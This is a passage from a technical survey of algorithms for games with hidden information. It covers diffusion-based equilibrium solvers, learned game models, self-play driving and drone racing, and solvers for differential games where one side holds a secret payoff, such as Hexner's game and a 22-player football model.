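Ordinary networks also tend to settle on a few of the moves that an equilibrium should mix. *DiffNash* (Wang, Satish and colleagues, 2026) instead uses diffusion models, the kind of network that generates images by gradually removing noise. Its algorithm samples moves from the current model, gives more weight to those that did well against the opponent, and retrains the model on the weighted samples. The total amount that players could gain by changing strategy was 35.6% lower than with the best rival method in a forest-protection game, and 24.7% lower in Colonel Blotto. Both are again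 one-move games. The theory applies to the average of the strategies under certain conditions, but does not account for the errors of a trained network.

### Adding one strategy at a time

Population methods keep a short list of complete strategies for each player. They find an equilibrium among the listed strategies, compute each player's best reply to it, add the replies to the lists and repeat. In rock-paper-scissors, if the lists contain only rock, the best reply is paper. Once paper is added, the equilibrium is to play paper, and the best reply is scissors. Once scissors is added, the equilibrium is the correct one for the full game, which is to play each throw a third of the time.

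This method, called double oracle, works without listing all possible moves, and Martin and Sandholm cite work that extends it to continuous games. Its guarantee depends on finding true best replies, which is easy with one or two controls but hard with many. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) train a neural network with reinforcement learning to find each reply. This makes the method usable in large games but removes the guarantee, because training can miss the best reply. In the comparison by Rudolph and colleagues, PSRO's strategies were mostly highly exploitable even in board games with short lists of moves.

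### Learning a model of the game

If no fast simulator exists, a program can try to learn one. DeepMind's MuZero did this for chess and Go. *Look-ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) extended the idea to games with hidden information with a program called LAMIR.

LAMIR's network converts what each player knows into a list of numbers. It uses these lists and both players' moves to predict the next lists, the reward and whether the game is over. LAMIR also learns to sort the information sets in each public state into a limited number of groups, which keeps the search small. During play, it searches this learned model of the game instead of the real game.

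LAMIR was trained alongside R-NaD, the algorithm behind DeepNash. In small games, LAMIR's strategies were less exploitable than R-NaD's. In large games, where public information sometimes left more than 10^18 possible states, LAMIR won up to 80% of its games against R-NaD. But LAMIR was designed only for games without chance events, and it still needs a list of moves. A strategy that is good in the learned game may also be poor in the real one.

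Holeček and Lisý's NashDreamer uses its learned model for training rather than for search. The model needs data on both players' moves during training to separate the rules of the game from the opponent's habits. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a model given only its own player's throws, against an opponent who always throws scissors, would learn that rock always wins. If it is given both players' throws, it can learn the rules from nine examples.

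In a version of tic-tac-toe with hidden moves, NashDreamer reached R-NaD's final exploitability with about a quarter as many real moves. In Battleship, the model helped magnetic mirror descent throughout training but helped R-NaD only in the earlier stages. In Leduc hold'em, the model made training worse because it did not represent the deal properly. A version with adjusted settings did better but sometimes dealt both players the same card.

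Holeček and Lisý proved that training converges to equilibrium if the model is perfect and fixed and the learning algorithm follows its equations exactly, but the real program only approximates these conditions. They argue that the failure in Leduc arises when a random event has many distinct outcomes and matters strategically. Small random disturbances such as wind may therefore be less of a problem for the model than a secret target chosen at random before the game.

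### Self-play in simulated traffic

With a fast enough simulator, researchers can skip the search and the learned model and train by self-play. At Apple, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues did this for driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their simulator, Gigaflow, places up to 150 cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians on a map. The same network, with six million parameters, controls them all. Each receives rewards for reaching its destination and penalties for things like collisions and running red lights. The weights of these rewards vary, so some drivers are cautious and others reckless.

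Only a modest amount of information is hidden. A driver sees the positions and speeds of nearby road users, with some noise, but not their acceleration, destination or driving style. The network has to handle different kinds of drivers, but it doesn't calculate beliefs about them.

Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres in under 10 days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. It cost under $8,000, based on the researchers' estimate of less than $5 per million kilometres. Like Ataraxos, the program skipped moves during training when their results were close to what it had predicted. It skipped up to 80% of moves this way.

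Trained without any human data, the policy beat specialized programs on three driving benchmarks. In one of them, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios based on real traffic, and the researchers judged that it could have avoided only five. It also averaged more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents, but in traffic made up of copies of itself. DORA's results in Diplomacy give reason to doubt that it would do as well in traffic with people.

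Sisask and colleagues tried a similar method on a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they hope to use it on a real car. One of their networks, a transformer, scored 29 out of 100 on routes in the CARLA simulator where Gigaflow's policy scored 93. This is weak evidence against self-play, because the transformer was about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's network and had 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500. It also collided about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy.

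Its failures show how much depends on the rewards. The penalty for running a red light applied only to cars that crossed a line in their own lane, so some cars drove around the line through the oncoming lane. The policies also had to cope with unknown physics. They made no real progress in CARLA until the researchers randomly varied how strongly the training cars responded to steering and acceleration, without telling the network by how much.

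It is unclear whether self-play itself produces good driving. *DriveZero* (2026) compares training a single car among other traffic with self-play, in which up to 11 cars share a policy and train together. Average performance was similar, and self-play had no consistent advantage even though the self-play versions trained for twice as many updates.

On real roads, one of the main challenges, according to *SPACeR* (2025), is that self-play driving differs from human driving. *SPACeR* therefore rewards cars for behaving as a model of human drivers predicts. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, add a small amount of human data to self-play. Both methods resemble the pull toward human play that made Diplodocus a better partner than DORA.

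### Racing drones against people

Drone racing tests learned policies on real hardware against some of the best human pilots. At a 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat every other autonomous team and three former human world champions. The organizers supplied the drones and designed the course. In *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, 张 (2026) reports that the Delft drone flew at up to 100 kilometres an hour using one forward-facing camera and motion sensors, without GPS or outside tracking. A small neural network trained by reinforcement learning sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. DeGeurin (2026) also describes the win in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*.

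In January 2026, the human champion Minchan Kim won the next round, beating a drone from another team, TII Racing, in a best-of-nine match. Few in the arena expected the result, according to Dajani (2026) in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*. The match went to the last race, in which the autonomous drone hit a gate and couldn't recover (DroneLife, 2026). Such a close match is weak evidence of which side was faster. In an earlier experiment without outside tracking, the human pilot's best lap was 5.04 seconds and the drone's was 5.60 (*On Your Own*, 2025).

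Opponents in these races have almost nothing to hide from each other. The drone's main uncertainty is about its own position, and the fastest route around the course is nearly the same whoever else is flying. The 2025 victory is strong evidence that learned policies can control fast motion, but it doesn't show that they can bluff or work out what an opponent knows.

Opponents matter more when drones fly close together. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), two drones trained in simulation with a reward for winning but none for speed or particular manoeuvres. They still learned to fly fast and race tactically, and their policies transferred to real drones more reliably than policies trained with rewards for progress along the course.

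*Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes races between autonomous drones and a human pilot who had practiced for two hours. The drones started after a random delay of 50 to 250 milliseconds to match human reaction times. But 42 cameras around the arena measured the drones' motion up to 400 times a second, an advantage the Delft drone didn't have. This tracking made the physical state almost fully known, and the main unknown was what the other racers would do next.

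Pursuit is closer to a zero-sum game than racing is, and *AgilePE* (2026) applies self-play to drones that chase and evade each other. Whether pursuit also tests hidden information depends on what each drone knows about the other. The best strategy requires no bluffing if each drone can track the other at all times, neither has a secret goal, and Isaacs' condition holds. But an evader with a secret destination has to decide how long to hide it.

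## A solvable class of physical games: one side holds the secret

An evader with a secret destination has only one fact to hide, and the pursuer may be able to see everything else about the chase. Mukesh Ghimire, Lei Zhang, Zhe Xu and Yi Ren, of Arizona State and Purdue universities, showed that games of this kind have much smaller trees than the previous section's counts suggest. They first posted the result in February 2025 as *A Scalable Solver for 2p0s Differential Games with One-Sided Payoff Information*, where "2p0s" stands for two-player zero-sum. A version named after its football example appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026.

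The games have I possible payoffs, called types. Before play begins, one is drawn at random and revealed only to player 1, the attacker. Player 2, the defender, knows the list of types and the probability of each. Both players see every position and every move. The attacker tries to minimize the total cost, and the defender tries to maximize it.

Ghimire and colleagues proved that, at any point in such a game, the attacker needs to randomize among at most I actions and the defender among at most I + 1, even though both have infinitely many available. Strategies that put all their probability on a few actions are called atomic. Over K time steps, the attacker's tree has I^K paths and the defender's has (I + 1)^K. A grid with U moves per player would have U^(2K) paths.

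### Where the idea comes from

Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this kind of secret in repeated games, where two players play the same simple game over and over and only one of them knows its payoffs. The informed player can profit from the secret only by acting on it, which gives it away. Aumann and Maschler showed how to calculate how much the informed player should reveal, which may be everything, nothing or a part. In their games, the informed player does all the revealing in the first round. Ghimire and colleagues point out that in a game of motion, the best moment to reveal something can come later, and there can be several such moments.

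In 1996 Bernard De Meyer introduced the dual game, which the uninformed player can use to calculate a strategy. In 2007 Pierre Cardaliaguet extended both ideas to differential games and proved that these games have a value, meaning that the lowest average cost the attacker can guarantee equals the highest the defender can force.

### When to give something away

Suppose the attacker is heading for one of two gates, north or south. The attacker could reveal nothing for one time step by making the same move whichever gate is the target. The table gives invented costs for doing this, including the cost of the rest of the game.

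| Defender's probability for the north gate | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's cost if the move reveals nothing | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

At a probability of 0 or 1, the defender knows which gate the attacker will go for and guards it. At 0.5, the attacker has to take a path that isn't the best route to either gate. At 0.2 and 0.8, the attacker can take a path that favours the more likely gate, while the defender still has to account for the other.

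If the belief is now 0.5, revealing nothing costs 0.4 and revealing the gate costs 0.3. The attacker can do better by revealing a little. Let action a be a turn to the north and action b a turn to the south. An attacker bound for the north gate chooses a with probability 0.8, and one bound for the south gate chooses it with probability 0.2. After seeing a, the defender raises the probability of north to

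0.5 · 0.8 / (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.2) = 0.8.

After seeing b, the defender lowers it to 0.2. Either way, the attacker's cost is now only 0.1. The defender can do no better even if the defender knows the attacker's probabilities exactly. An attacker headed for the south gate bluffs one time in five by turning north.

On a graph of cost against belief, this strategy replaces the hump in the middle with a straight line between the points at 0.2 and 0.8, an operation mathematicians call convexification. If the curve is already bowl-shaped around the current belief, any split would raise the average cost, so the attacker should reveal nothing.

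The new beliefs must average out to the old one, so the attacker can't mislead the defender on average. To move the belief to p_k with probability λ_k, an attacker of type i chooses action k with probability λ_k · p_k(i)/p(i). In the example, the north type chooses action a with probability 0.5 · 0.8/0.5 = 0.8.

Cardaliaguet's method applies the same operation at every time step, working backwards from the end:

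V(t, x, p) = Vex_p { minᵤ maxᵥ [ V(t + τ, x + τ f(x, u, v), p) + τ Σᵢ pᵢ lᵢ(u, v) ] }.

This is the previous section's backward calculation, except that it averages the running costs lᵢ over the types and then uses Vex_p to convexify the result in the belief p. At the end of the game, V is the average of the types' final costs.

### Why I actions are enough

With two types, a belief is a single number, and the line that replaces a hump has two ends. With three types, the beliefs fill a triangle, and the cost is a surface above it. Each point on the convexified surface lies on the original surface, on a line between two of the original surface's points, or on a flat triangle with three of those points as corners. With I types, the attacker never needs more than I of these points.

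Each corner is a belief that the attacker can lead the opponent to hold. Once the opponent holds it, the attacker has no reason to reveal more in that step. Isaacs' condition then ensures that a single action is best at each corner, so the attacker needs at most *I* actions for *I* corners.

Counterfactual regret minimization (CFR) produces the same convexification without being explicitly programmed to. Ghimire, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* that CFR's mixed strategies satisfy the same equations. But CFR has to consider every move on the grid to find the few that matter.

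### The defender's targets

The defender's problem is harder. Suppose the attacker has turned north and the defender now puts the probability that the attacker is bound for the north gate at 0.8. If the defender makes the best move for that belief, an attacker bound for the south gate may do better by turning north every time. Unsafe subgame solving in poker carries the same risk.

In the Coin Toss game from the section on Libratus, the missing information is what player 1 could have earned by selling. Player 2 needs it to find the right mix of guesses, because in equilibrium player 2 believes that heads and tails are equally likely when player 1 plays on, so every guess looks equally good.

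De Meyer's dual game uses such amounts in place of beliefs. The defender has a target p̂ᵢ for each type, which is the cost that the defender aims to impose on an attacker of that type. As costs accumulate, the program subtracts them from the targets. At the end, the defender pays the largest remaining shortfall,

V*(T, x, p̂) = maxᵢ [ p̂ᵢ − gᵢ(x) ],

where gᵢ is the final cost for type i. A defender who minimizes this is protected against every type, whatever the attacker did earlier.

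The starting targets come from the slope of the attacker's value function. In the gate example, the convexified cost is flat at 0.1 between beliefs of 0.2 and 0.8. The tangent line at 0.5 therefore has a height of 0.1 at beliefs of 0 and 1, so the defender's target is 0.1 for each gate. Ghimire and colleagues note that these targets are the same values that ReBeL's network returns for each private state.

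The defender also convexifies, but over targets. Because beliefs must add up to 1, only I − 1 of them can vary freely, while all I targets can. The extra dimension adds one more corner, so the defender may need I + 1 actions.

In each of the two problems, the other player gives a best reply, so a program can solve the problems separately and avoid the cycling seen in self-play. This separation depends on only one player having a secret.

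### From theorem to program

The first solver, which Ghimire and colleagues call CAMS (for "continuous-action mixed-strategy"), also works backwards. One time step before the end, it samples many combinations of positions and beliefs. For each, it searches for the attacker's I actions, the probability that each type plays each action, and the defender's best replies. It trains a neural network on the resulting values, then uses the network to solve the previous time step. A second run does the same for the defender, with targets in place of beliefs.

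At each point, CAMS solves a much smaller problem than a solver with a grid of moves does, and the problem's size doesn't depend on the number of moves. But with a grid, any solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. The problem that CAMS solves can have many solutions that are only locally best, and the program may stop at one of them. The solver may therefore miss the good atomic strategy that the theorem guarantees exists.

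### Hexner's game

A game with a known solution can show whether the solver works. In Hexner's game, published in 1979, two players move on a plane by controlling their own acceleration. There are two possible targets, and only the attacker knows which is real. The attacker wants to finish closer to it than the defender does, and each player is penalized for accelerating.

The attacker should first move as if the target were midway between the two possible targets, then fully reveal the real one at a critical time. The defender copies this exactly, aiming first for the midpoint and then for the real target.

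To find the critical time, let d₁(t) be the rate at which the attacker loses by aiming for the midpoint instead of the real target, and let d₂(t) be the same rate for the defender. The attacker should reveal the target at

t_r = argmin over t of ∫₀ᵗ ( d₁(s) − d₂(s) ) ds,

which is when concealment has done the defender the most harm relative to what it has cost the attacker.

In *Fast Strategy Solving for the Informed Player*, Ghimire, Xu and Ren (2026) use a version in which the penalty for accelerating toward either target is a quarter as large for the attacker as for the defender. Early in the game, the attacker loses less by waiting because it can catch up later with little penalty. Near the end, it has little time to catch up, and because its penalty for accelerating is so small, it gives up more by aiming for the wrong point.

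Ghimire and colleagues first compared CAMS with CFR+, magnetic mirror descent (MMD) and another version of CFR on a one-step form of the game. The other algorithms chose from grids of 16 to 144 actions. They needed more computation as the grid grew, while the amount CAMS needed stayed the same.

The next test compared CAMS with Deep CFR, which uses neural networks in place of a table of regrets, on a four-step game. The grid game has about 43 million paths with 9 actions per player and 4.3 billion with 16 actions, while the attacker's atomic tree has 16 paths. The accelerations CAMS chose were much closer to the exact solution than those Deep CFR chose.

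Part of that gap is rounding error. Nine actions allow only three values in each direction, so even a perfect solution of the grid game could miss the right acceleration. Deep CFR also ran for only 100 iterations with 16 actions, compared with 1,000 iterations with nine. The test shows that grids take a lot of computation, but it doesn't show how well CFR would do with much more of it.

In Ghimire and colleagues' results, the solver found the right kind of strategy, but the attacker concealed the target until 0.60 ± 0.06 seconds, while the exact critical time is 0.5 seconds. Solving the attacker's side, along with the defender's best replies, took 5 minutes on a laptop.

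Reinforcement learning can use the theorem too, since a policy needs only a few candidate actions and each type's probability of choosing each one. In this setting, R-NaD, the algorithm behind DeepNash, did better than the policy-gradient methods PPO and MMD, the opposite of what Rudolph and colleagues had found in board games. The result comes from one game, Hexner's, so it is weak evidence that R-NaD suits continuous games better in general, but it shows that a ranking from board games may not hold in continuous ones.

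### Football with 22 players

In American football, the offence agrees on a play in secret and the defence has to work out what it is. In 2024 Ghimire and colleagues solved a one-on-one version, in which an attacker had to get past a defender without being caught. Getting caught carried an infinite penalty, and they extended Cardaliaguet's theorem to allow for such constraints. The solution showed at which positions and defender's beliefs the attacker should make deceptive moves.

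The 2025 paper models a football play with all 22 people on the field. The offence knows whether the play is a quarterback run or a throw, and the defence knows only the probability of each. Each team acts as a single player that controls 11 people. If each person can accelerate along two axes, with ten possible values for each axis, a team has 10^22 possible moves per step. Over ten steps, the two teams together have 10^440 possible paths.

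With two types, the offence's atomic tree has 2^10 = 1,024 paths and the defence's has 3^10 = 59,049. Ghimire and colleagues solved the game in 30 minutes on a laptop. In the solution, the offence moves the same way for both plays during the first 0.5 seconds, then reveals which play it is running.

On their project page, Ghimire and colleagues compare the run to the football play "Inside Zone", in which the blockers move together and the runner picks a gap between them. They compare the throw to "Naked Bootleg Right", in which the quarterback fakes a handoff and runs out to the right without blockers.

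This comparison is loose. Playbooks contain many plays, so some resemblance to one of them is likely, and the simulation simplifies the physics. Real offences also choose from far more than two plays, and real defences hide their own plans. The football result shows that the solver can handle a large game, with 44 continuous controls. The evidence that it finds nearly correct strategies comes mainly from Hexner's game.

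### Where the savings stop

The trees still grow exponentially with the number of time steps, as does Ghimire and colleagues' bound on the solver's computation. The table shows how quickly this growth outweighs the savings.

| Types | Time steps | Attacker's paths | Defender's paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.8 million | 60 million |
| 2 | 20 | 1 million | 3.5 billion |
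| 2 | 100 | 10^30 | 10^48 |
| 1,326 | 10 | 10^31 | 10^31 |

A ten-second chase with ten decisions per second has 100 time steps, too many for a program to list every possible sequence of play. The program could reduce the number of steps by letting the attacker reveal information only at selected moments, but those might not include the right one.

The last row sets the number of types to 1,326, the number of two-card hands in hold'em. Poker programs already consider only a few bet sizes in each situation, so a limit of 1,326 actions would not reduce their work. The theorem helps when the secret has few possible values and there are many possible moves, the reverse of poker and Stratego.

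The proof also assumes that the defender knows every possible payoff, the starting probabilities, the laws of motion and the equilibrium itself. Both players must see and remember the complete physical state, so the theorem doesn't apply to a pursuer who loses sight of the evader, or to two drones with slightly different measurements of each other's position. The motion must be deterministic, so the model excludes random gusts of wind.

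### Re-solving when there is noise

Cardaliaguet and Rainer had already addressed part of this problem in theory when they proved, in *Stochastic differential games with asymmetric information*, that a game with random disturbances and secret payoffs still has a value. But the disturbances also add branches to the game tree, because the same moves can lead to many different positions.

The 2026 follow-up by Ghimire and colleagues deals with noise by re-solving the rest of the game at every time step, much as DeepStack does in poker. The attacker can do this without alternative payoffs, because the defender has no secret and the attacker knows which beliefs its own strategy has produced. Re-solving fast enough is difficult, since a solution that takes minutes comes too late.

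To gain speed, the researchers limited themselves to games in which positions change linearly with the controls and costs are quadratic. If the attacker's probabilities for each action are fixed, the value at every point in the tree is a quadratic function of the state. The program needs to store only the function's coefficients, and a formula gives both players' best controls. The solver computes these controls from the end of the tree back to the start. It then calculates how the total cost would change if the attacker revealed slightly more or less at each point, adjusts the probabilities accordingly, and repeats the process. This method solved Hexner's game in under a minute and recovered the critical time of about 0.5 seconds.

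The researchers then simulated a drone with two possible landing zones, under attack by an adversary whose velocity varies at random. Over 1,600 runs, re-solving at each step lowered the drone's cost by 0.105 on average, compared with following a strategy computed in advance (95% interval 0.088 to 0.123). The change varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.366. If the changes followed a bell curve, re-solving would have made the result worse in about four runs out of ten.

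A re-solve took 71.5 milliseconds on average, within the game's time step of 100 milliseconds. But the standard deviation was 59.6 milliseconds, so some solves probably took too long for a real drone. The method covers only the attacker. Ghimire and colleagues leave a fast solver for the defender to future work, because they can't use the quadratic structure as fully in the dual game. They tested the method only in simulation, so how well it would work with a real drone's sensor errors and delays is still unknown.

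### Secret abilities

A player can also hide what it is able to do. In *On Type Deception in Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*, Milzman and Maity (2026) study a game in which one player is either a stronger or a weaker type. The opponent sees the player's motion but not the effort behind it. Both types move identically at first, so the opponent cannot tell which one it faces. When they later begin to move differently, the opponent immediately knows the player's type.

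This reduces the search to one number, the time when the player reveals the secret. For each candidate time, the program solves the second phase as a game without secrets and the first as a game in which both types must follow the same rule of motion. In a pursuit example, the best time fell partway through the game, so the player did better by hiding an ability at first, even though it couldn't use the ability while hiding it.

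The result is less complete than the theorem for secret payoffs. The opponent's beliefs can only stay as they were or become certain, which rules out partial revelation like that in the gate example. Milzman and Maity also restrict the informed player's strategies, because it is unclear what the opponent should believe after a move that neither type was supposed to make. They judge the strategy by its average over both types, so a player who has just learned its type might prefer to abandon the plan. They leave this problem open.

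In *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026), two attackers try to reach an area that one defender protects. The attackers have different top speeds, which the defender doesn't know. Each speed can lie anywhere in a continuous range, so there are infinitely many types and a limit of I actions doesn't help. According to the paper, differential games with incomplete information still "lack mature methods".

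### Secrets on both sides

The theory also covers some games in which both players have secrets. Cardaliaguet's original theorem allows each player to have a private type if chance draws the two independently. *Differential games with asymmetric and correlated information* (2014) extends the analysis to correlated types, where one player's secret can be a clue to the other's. *Differential games with asymmetric information and without Isaacs condition* (2014) proves that a value exists even when it matters who moves first. This value is the limit of the values of games with ever shorter time steps.

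Knowing that a value exists doesn't provide a practical way to compute the strategies. When only one player has a secret, each player's problem is manageable because the opponent can give a best reply. If both have secrets, each has to hide their own while trying to learn the other's, so the two problems can no longer be solved separately.

Hidden positions complicate these games further. In *Best Response Dynamics for Zero-Sum Dynamic Games with Partial-Asymmetric Information* (2026), a pursuer and an evader each receive partial, noisy measurements of the state. Each has to estimate the state, then the other's estimate, then the other's estimate of that estimate, and so on without end. The players take turns adopting a best response to the other's latest strategy, and every round adds another layer of estimates.

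In simulation, the value of the game stopped changing after a few rounds, so the deeper layers brought no benefit. Obscuro's developers relied on a similar assumption when they cut off long chains of "I think that you think" reasoning in Fog of War chess. But the players in this pursuit game could use only linear strategies with no randomness of their own, so the result doesn't cover bluffs like the attacker's random turn at the gates.
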